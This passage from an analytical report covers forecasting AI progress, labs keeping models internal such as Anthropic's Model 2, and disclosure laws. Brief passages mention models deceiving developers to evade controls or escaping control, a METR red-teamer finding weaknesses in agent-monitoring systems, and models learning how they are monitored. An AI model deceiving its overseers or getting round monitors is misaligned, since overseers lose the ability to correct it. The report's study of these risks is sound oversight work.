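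Epoch AI's data does not include Mythos Preview. The research organisation Globaia describes a November 2026 assessment in which METR, which had access to information about newer unreleased models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### How long does a break take to detect?

*Rosetta Stone* tested whether its index could reveal a sudden acceleration. It generated artificial scores in which the speed of progress doubled at a known date, then fitted a line with one bend to them. It counted an acceleration as detected if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend. With a moderate amount of noise, detection took two to three months when every model accelerated. An eightfold acceleration took about as long to detect as a twofold one, but an eightfold increase in noise made detection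 take about four times as long.

The test also gave many false alarms. When the researchers generated scores with no acceleration, the test still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

On real scores, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. The threshold for detecting an acceleration was 2, so the test narrowly missed the clearest one on record. The estimated date is five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the method dates the change imprecisely or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

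Firm evidence of acceleration took much longer than three months to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) came out 19 months after o1. It compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and checking its predictions for later models. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, generally predicted best, and the reasoning line was about two to three times as steep as the other. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the data could not show whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

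The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The fourth, based on an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks, conditions that developers have not focused on training for. The measure also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change is harder to detect.

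These delays begin when a model's scores become public. If a company keeps its best model private for six months, people tracking public scores can't start looking for the bend until those six months are over.

### Forecasts of contest mathematics

Forecasters can use information that a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a promising paper or a rumour. But their record on AI and mathematics is poor, and they have usually underestimated the pace of progress.

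In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned for MATH, a set of 12,500 school contest problems. The best model at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt wrote that even this pace seemed wild to him. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

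The forecasters could not have read about every method that made Minerva work. Google trained an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out many solutions to each problem, and chose the most common answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work step by step, did not appear until January 2022, so the forecasters would have had to expect somebody to invent something like it without knowing what it would be.

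The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Specialists in AI gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. The median forecast dates were 2030 for the specialists and 2035 for the superforecasters, but AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

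The institute later checked four AI questions from the tournament, including this one and MATH. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%. Specialists did better, with an average of 24.6%, but they had still thought the outcomes unlikely.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on in 2021, but they did disagree about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Neither company's gold-medal model solved the hardest problem in 2025. The gold medal is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because his 16% minimum was only twice Christiano's estimate.

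### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, notes how quickly AI went from Olympiad medals to problems that nobody had solved. The Riemann hypothesis fell just sixteen months after the 2025 Olympiad. The widely reported forecast of 2035 came from *When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?*, a question on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, links to it and confirms that 2035 was the central estimate only days before the announcement. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

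The median alone makes the forecasters look more certain than they were. The Riemann forecast appears among the related questions listed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). As of July 2025, the median of 65 forecasters was April 2044, but they also gave a 25% chance of a solution before mid-2030.

Mowshowitz says the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026. It then moved several years earlier in about four months, as AI companies published a series of mathematical results. He warns that many Metaculus users do not update their predictions regularly, so the best-informed forecasters probably expected a solution somewhat before 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026.

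A base rate helps to show how much the forecasters had already allowed for AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that half of all notable conjectures remain unproved after 100 years. If the half-life is h and the chance of a proof stays constant, the probability of one within time t is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

At the historical half-life of 100 years, the chance in any 40-day period is 0.08%. The Metaculus forecasters' median of 2035 implies a half-life of about nine years and a 40-day chance of about 0.9%. Their rate was more than ten times the historical one and still too low.

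Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast by Claude, which gave the proof a 0.05% chance of appearing within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A forecast that ignored AI and used only the history of mathematics would also give about 0.05%. Claude later recognised that it should have taken the question itself as a sign that something might already have happened.

Forecasters did better on broader questions. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* showed a 58% chance, with 182 forecasters. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the six unsolved problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also one of the six, in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If the six problems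 had been independent and equally likely to be solved, a 58% chance overall would have meant only 13% for each. People can therefore correctly expect a breakthrough without knowing which one it will be.

A forecast also depends on the exact wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge's proof would fail the first condition because he guided Claude, and a proof that met it could still wait years for publication. People who want a warning need to know when the ability first exists, which could be years before the question resolves.

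### Forecasts that were too fast

Famous surprises mostly involve forecasts that were too slow, because people seldom remember an advance that failed to arrive. Many other forecasts were too fast. In 2016 Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He suggested that hospitals stop training new radiologists, but five years later hospitals were still hiring them.

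One of Steinhardt's 2021 forecasts overestimated progress. The forecasters expected image classifiers to reach about 70% accuracy by June 2022 on pictures subtly altered to fool them. The best result was about 67%.

METR found a larger error in a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers worked on their own software projects with and without AI tools. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by almost 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools available that spring.

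In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard software test, to reach 85% by the middle of that year, but it was about 75%. When they reviewed their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Several of these errors concern reliability or usefulness at work, while the forecasts that were too slow mostly concern problems with checkable answers. This fits Epoch AI's finding about where progress accelerated, although SWE-bench is an exception because it also has checkable answers. A forecaster who responded to past surprises by making every predicted date earlier would probably have done better on mathematics and worse on radiology.

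Markets can overcorrect too. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the price rose from 5% to more than 50% on a bet that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the rise was an overreaction.

### Wrong about the date, or about what was possible?

Most of the Riemann forecasters expected somebody to solve the problem, but not so soon. Forecasters on the Metaculus question about independent AI took the same view, putting only 7.3% on a date after January 2070. The MATH forecasters also expected models to pass 50%, but their estimate was three years too late.

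An error about what is possible is more serious than an error about timing. New results can gradually correct a predicted date, but people who rule something out have no reason to watch for it and may explain away the early evidence. Häggström gives the example of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who in September 2024 accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Before AlexNet, the specialists who doubted that anyone could train large neural networks made a similar mistake.

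People also disagree about what to learn from a failed forecast. Häggström discusses the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may simply have been easier than everyone thought, which would make the proof weaker evidence of the AI's capability. He quotes a reply from Nate Soares of MIRI, who accepts the point but adds that much more efficient AI methods might also be easier to find than expected. The suggestion is therefore not very reassuring, although one surprising proof is little evidence of how hard a different problem is.

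Some forecasters have been wrong about what AI could already do. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology specialists and superforecasters when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The typical answer was after 2030. Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and found that it had already reached that level. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, so an early version existed while many of the specialists were still making their forecasts.

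## How much do AI companies now keep to themselves, and for how long?

Forecasters work mostly from what AI companies make public, so they fall behind when companies publish less or hold their best models back. Companies have clearly become more secretive about how they build models. It is harder to tell whether they also keep finished models to themselves for longer, because most of the relevant dates are private.

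### Less is public about how models are made

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives up to 100 points for disclosing information such as the sources of training data, the compute used in training and how customers use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

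The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change at the companies with the most capable models. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, compared with 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. The researchers also changed the scoring criteria for 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all finished in the bottom half.

The 2024 average was also unusually high. That year the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 criteria. If all of that information earned points, the average without it would have been about 41, close to the 2023 and 2025 averages. In 2025 Anthropic and five other companies did not send a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Part of the rise and fall therefore reflects how willing companies were to answer the researchers' questions.

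Some of the decline is real, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's researchers, notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies in the 2025 index, stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had given as 6 × 10²³ FLOP a year earlier.

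Companies' training data and training compute are among the things they disclose least about, and an outsider would need to know both to anticipate the next model. Companies publish plenty of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen similar questions before.

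Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their largest models. The highest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute has continued to rise. Models may have kept growing without the reported counts showing it, because the companies most likely to have larger ones have stopped reporting their size.

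Losing the parameter counts may not matter much, because size is a poor guide to ability. The same survey describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, that does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Training compute is more informative, and outsiders can estimate it, but their estimates have become less certain. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-4 "likely" and its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". Its data include no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026.

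Companies have also become slower to publish research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategically important. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer today. Google DeepMind still publishes many papers, so the total might not show the change. The embargo applies to the papers that would help outsiders most, and six months is long enough for a company to train a model with a new method before anyone else reads about it.

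But companies now publish much more about what their models can do and what might go wrong. Anthropic wrote a full system card for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it had not made generally available.

None of this shows whether a company has a better model that it hasn't released. The Transparency Index covers only each company's flagship model, so a company could score 100 while its staff used a stronger model that nobody outside had heard of.

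### How long do models stay inside?

Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. They approve of this because companies use the time for safety testing, and suggest the delay could also give society a chance to prepare. For example, security firms could use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

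Exact dates are rare. For each model, the table gives the earliest public evidence that it existed and compares this with its release.

| Model | Earliest evidence | Release | Interval | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | In-house about six months before release | 14 March 2023 | About 6 months | Stix and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| o1 | Unknown | 12 September 2024 (early version) | Unknown | OpenAI |
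| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Announced 19 July 2025 | Unknown, but not by 28 August 2025 | At least 40 days | OpenAI; Delaney and Acharya |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (selected customers) | 42 days | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | By 25 June 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
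| Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | 24 July 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In existence by 15 July 2026 | None planned | No end date | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results, August 2026 | About five weeks later | At least 5 weeks | OpenAI; Axios |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | 1 September 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's October mathematics model | Results published 6 October 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 49 days | OpenAI; Mills |

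We know how long a company had a model before releasing it only for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. The interval for GPT-4 was about four times as long as for Mythos Preview, but two cases can't show a trend. The other figures are minimums, because they start when a company announced a model or published its results, and staff must have had it before then. Companies chose to reveal most of these dates, so the known intervals may well be shorter than typical ones.

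The 42 days for Mythos Preview also understate how long most people waited. On 28 May, Anthropic said it would release models with comparable cyber abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, was out by 25 June. Ordinary customers therefore got a roughly comparable model between 93 and 121 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview.

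Outsiders can sometimes estimate how long a company had a finished model before releasing it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says its staff used this model extensively before releasing it in September, but does not say when they began. It also says that METR had ten working days to test the model before its release, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The finished model had therefore probably existed for at least two weeks, and at most about three months, when it was released.

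Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep more models internal as AI gets better at research, because a company that sells such a model gives its competitors the same help. They cite an early example, "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and offered only to its engineers. That tool was useful mainly because it knew Google's code, so it is a less serious case than an internal model that was better than anything on the market would be.

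### Anthropic's Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed that its staff were relying on a model more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest it offered to customers. Anthropic disclosed the model, which it called Model 2, in its August Risk Report, one of a series on the risks of all its models, released or not. The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, so Anthropic had Model 2 for at least 30 days before outsiders learned of it.

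SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data for other models and automate further engineering work. The company had no plans to release it. Anthropic also had a Model 1, which was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and which it did not expect to use widely even internally.

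The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Anthropic described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it led by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

The lead was larger on a test of the company's own work. Anthropic gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers there later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and put little effort into its general skills, which would explain why it gained so little on the broader index.

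In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic said that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these. Mowshowitz thinks the model might simply be specialised, but also suggests that Anthropic could be holding it back because it is dangerous or because releasing it would help competitors.

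The company's explanation is plausible, because preparing a model for sale takes a lot of testing, which may not be worthwhile for a small improvement when a better version is coming soon. The next release supports this explanation. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a different model, which scored about 2.5 points above Mythos 5 on the same index. By that measure, customers probably had access to a model as capable as Model 2 within seven weeks of 15 July. The comparison is rough because each score is uncertain by several points and Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models.

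Still, an exploratory model can do much of a company's work. If training such models is routine, there have probably been others. Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it. The case also shows that general test scores can miss the most important lead. A company a month ahead overall may be further ahead in AI research, which would help it build the next model faster.

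### Stronger models by November

Three months later, the gap between public and private models appeared wider. The sources for Mills's 24 November Axios report called the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic "far more powerful" than the public ones, a much stronger description than Anthropic had given of Model 2. The two companies' recent mathematical results lend some support to the sources' description. But the report gives no test scores for these models, so readers can't tell whether the gap had grown or the sources were describing a similar gap in stronger terms.

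Some people inside and outside the companies questioned whether to train new models at all, not only whether to keep the best ones internal. One proposal was to keep the best models internal but sell products based on them, for example in science or office work. Outsiders would then see some of what the models could do but could not test them freely.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covered training and internal use as well as release. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the stronger models existed.

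Caution about releasing a model can therefore conflict with openness about its existence. A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from customers who might misuse it, but also prolongs the time when only its staff know what the model can do. The company could avoid much of this conflict by publishing test results while keeping the model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

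### How long can a company keep an advance to itself?

AI companies are not very good at keeping secrets. Delaney and Acharya describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned about the design of its models. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, an American cost-cutting body, accidentally made at least 52 of xAI's internal models accessible to outsiders. Such breaches don't necessarily inform the public, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet.

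Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, because they remember which experiments worked even if their employer stops them from taking documents. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown all worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

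Rivals often find similar methods anyway. Google DeepMind announced the same Olympiad score as OpenAI two days later, and DeepSeek published a reasoning model about four months after o1 appeared. Anthropic did not expect to stay ahead for long with Mythos. In the draft announcement that leaked in March, it described the model as a sign of "an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit software flaws (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

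The most systematic evidence comes from *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that from January 2026 until about May, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

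Four months may be an underestimate. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best reasoning models. Also, a model trained to do well on popular tests may match an older rival's scores but be less useful in practice.

A more basic problem is that the four months run from the release of a closed model, not from its first internal use. Outsiders can't score a model that they can't test, so Epoch AI's comparison has to leave out whatever the companies are keeping back. The full delay has two parts:

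time until an open equivalent = time in internal use + lag after release

If a company keeps a model in-house for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months later, the total delay is about five and a half months. With the six months that GPT-4 spent in-house, it would be ten months. The delay can't be calculated for Model 2, because there is no release date and the public has no way to test it.

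The lag might also be longer for models that companies never release. Rivals catch up partly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, and nobody outside Anthropic can query Model 2. Rivals also learn from a release that an approach works, which makes them more willing to pay for their own large attempt. Departing staff could still pass on the method and the knowledge that it works, but that would help competitors long before it helped the public.

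## What must AI companies disclose before they release a model?

American law does not require an AI company to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. In California, the largest companies must send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from such use, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires companies to report very large models, in principle before training ends, but it is less clear whether this covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

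### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of such models. Most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

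SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

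The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to approve the act only with amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can come before training is finished. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their other duties.

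| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Due before training ends | Nothing about the model | Statement of the company's owners and contacts | Notification that the model will pass the threshold |
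| Due during internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Safety framework, if the Act applies |
| Due by release | Public report on the model's risks | The same | Detailed confidential report on the model |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, release report, yearly incident summary | The same | List of systemic-risk models, summary of training data |

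Both states also require companies to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Both states require a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Lending a model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment. Reports on internal use stay confidential, and both states exempt them from public-records laws.

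California and New York may not keep these rules for long. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would do so for three years.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large company based in San Francisco, with researchers in New York and Dublin, starts a training run on 1 February 2027. The run takes 90 days and uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a steady pace, it passes the European threshold on the second day and the American one after 18 days. Staff use the model from early May until the end of October, mainly to write code and design experiments. The company then replaces it with a better model, having never released the first.

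- **Before the run:** New York requires a current statement of who owns the company and whom to contact. The company probably filed one for an earlier model, and it has to renew the statement only every two years or when the details change. California requires no notice of the run. If the European rules apply, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.
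- **Early May:** Staff start using the model. The company must follow its own published framework for reviewing risks before "extensive" internal use, but it doesn't have to publish the review.
- **30 June:** If the company reports at the end of each quarter, California and New York receive their first summaries covering the model about eight weeks after staff began using it.
- **30 September:** The states receive a second summary, a month before the company retires the model.
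- **End of October:** The company stops using the model and has nothing to announce.

If there is no serious incident, the American public never learns that the model existed. California's yearly summary covers incidents, so it would not mention the model either.

The Dublin office matters because the EU's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the European market, and Kwon and Casper argue that internal use in the EU can count as doing so. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use, which can include the developer's own use. The recital exempts some purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties, and Kwon and Casper note that important boundaries are still untested. The argument for coverage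 would be much weaker if the company kept the model away from its Dublin staff.

A quarterly summary can arrive weeks after a company starts using a model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the company sent its summary to California's emergency office at the end of March, the office received it 35 days after that use began, five days after Fortune published the leak and a week before the public announcement.

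The summary might also contain little about what the model can do. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, but the company does not have to name the model, give its test scores or compare it with released models. A company that judged the risk low could send a short, reassuring summary about a model a year ahead of anything on sale. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also omits part of what would make an advance decisive. It would not cover an AI that gave its owner a lasting lead over every competitor, or every government, unless the AI also threatened mass injury or enormous property damage.

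### Why regulators could miss an important model

Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensive" internal use. A company may begin with a few experiments, let the model write some code, and end up relying on it for most of its research without making a clear decision to deploy it. The model may also change during this time. In one of their examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to report anything before the next quarterly summary.

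Even a detailed summary would be hard to check, because the companies send their own conclusions without the underlying test data and neither state has an independent way to verify them. By contrast, American nuclear regulators have inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

A regulator with strong powers could still fail to use them. Kwon and Casper discuss a federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model used only inside the company. The bill's ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not cover internal use either, because the bill defines deployment as giving outsiders access.

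New York's registration rule partly solves this problem by identifying the companies, but not their models. The state's new AI office can require extra information in the registration statement, so it might be able to ask each company for a list of its largest models, including unreleased ones, without a new law.

The rules on incidents leave out some important warning signs. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or another catastrophic harm, so a company would not have to report the theft of a dangerous model that the thief had not yet used. The law is stricter about deception. Even if nobody has been hurt, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

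California and New York also have different rules for sharing the reports they receive. California's SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but it contains no such permission for internal-use summaries. New York's law allows its office to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

Employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that a summary is misleading. California's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who noticed a sudden leap in a model's ability while working on something else might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law,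 which protects employees who report legal violations. That law might not protect the engineer if the leap was alarming but the company had done nothing illegal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections at all.

#### Will outsiders be able to check?

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they say. So far, the state has relied on trusting companies more than on checking their claims. The report accepts that California still needs to build up its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

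Illinois's law is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has created a system of approved auditors, but companies don't have to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory checks, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on 18 November, but a new legal duty would take longer.

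### What else could companies disclose?

Stix and colleagues have proposed regular reports on internal models, along with outside evaluations or oversight bodies. Charnock and colleagues turn the general idea into a list of questions. They would give priority to four:

- How do the company's internal models differ from its public ones in important areas, such as cyberattacks?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
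- What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about differences would reveal the most about an approaching advance. A company could answer it in a paragraph, and outsiders would learn from even a vague answer that a stronger model exists. Answers to the question about human review could show whether AI is taking over the work of building its successors.

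Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. In the invented case, the start of internal use in May would probably count as such a change, so a report would be due well before the end of June. The researchers admit that nobody has yet defined "significant" precisely, and that frequent changes could encourage rushed reports. They discuss a proposal to require a new report whenever a change undermines the company's earlier argument that its internal use is safe.

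Kwon and Casper consider a trigger that would be harder to manipulate, based on the total computing power a company has used to run a model. A regulator could check this more easily than whether use was "extensive". But a company could set off the trigger by running a harmless model billions of times, or do something dangerous with a barely used model without setting it off.

#### The case against wider disclosure

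Companies have several good reasons to resist disclosure. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, including a new training run long before release. If competitors learned that a company had moved most of its chips to internal AI research, they might hurry to do the same, so a disclosure rule meant to reduce danger could intensify the race.

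Publishing descriptions of safeguards could help attackers get around them, and models might learn from published accounts of how their developers monitor them. Sending the details only to a regulator reduces these risks, but an office that held secrets from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. SB 53 requires California's office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

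Reporting also costs money and staff time. Charnock and colleagues have not estimated the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Running difficult tests on every model would be expensive, and companies might test less if they had to publish bad results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a broader worry in the federal government that too much regulation will slow AI development.

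These objections apply much more strongly to publishing technical details than to disclosing that a model exists. A company could tell the public roughly how far ahead its best internal model is, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and give a regulator the evidence in private. Charnock and colleagues recommend dividing disclosure this way. Telling the public would still give competitors a reason to work faster, but they already hear rumours that don't reach the public or most officials.

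*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. So disclosure has some support even among people who would oppose stricter regulation.

### Voluntary disclosure and its limits

Companies already disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic told the public about Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Charnock and colleagues note that METR was able to examine the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI when it compared the risks of their internal use. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

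SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including statements they had no duty to make. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces these penalties. A company can also avoid this liability by not making voluntary statements.

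In October 2026, METR showed how incomplete even an unusually open company's public account can be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to their training and the company's safeguards, so its main reason for confidence will weaken as the models improve.

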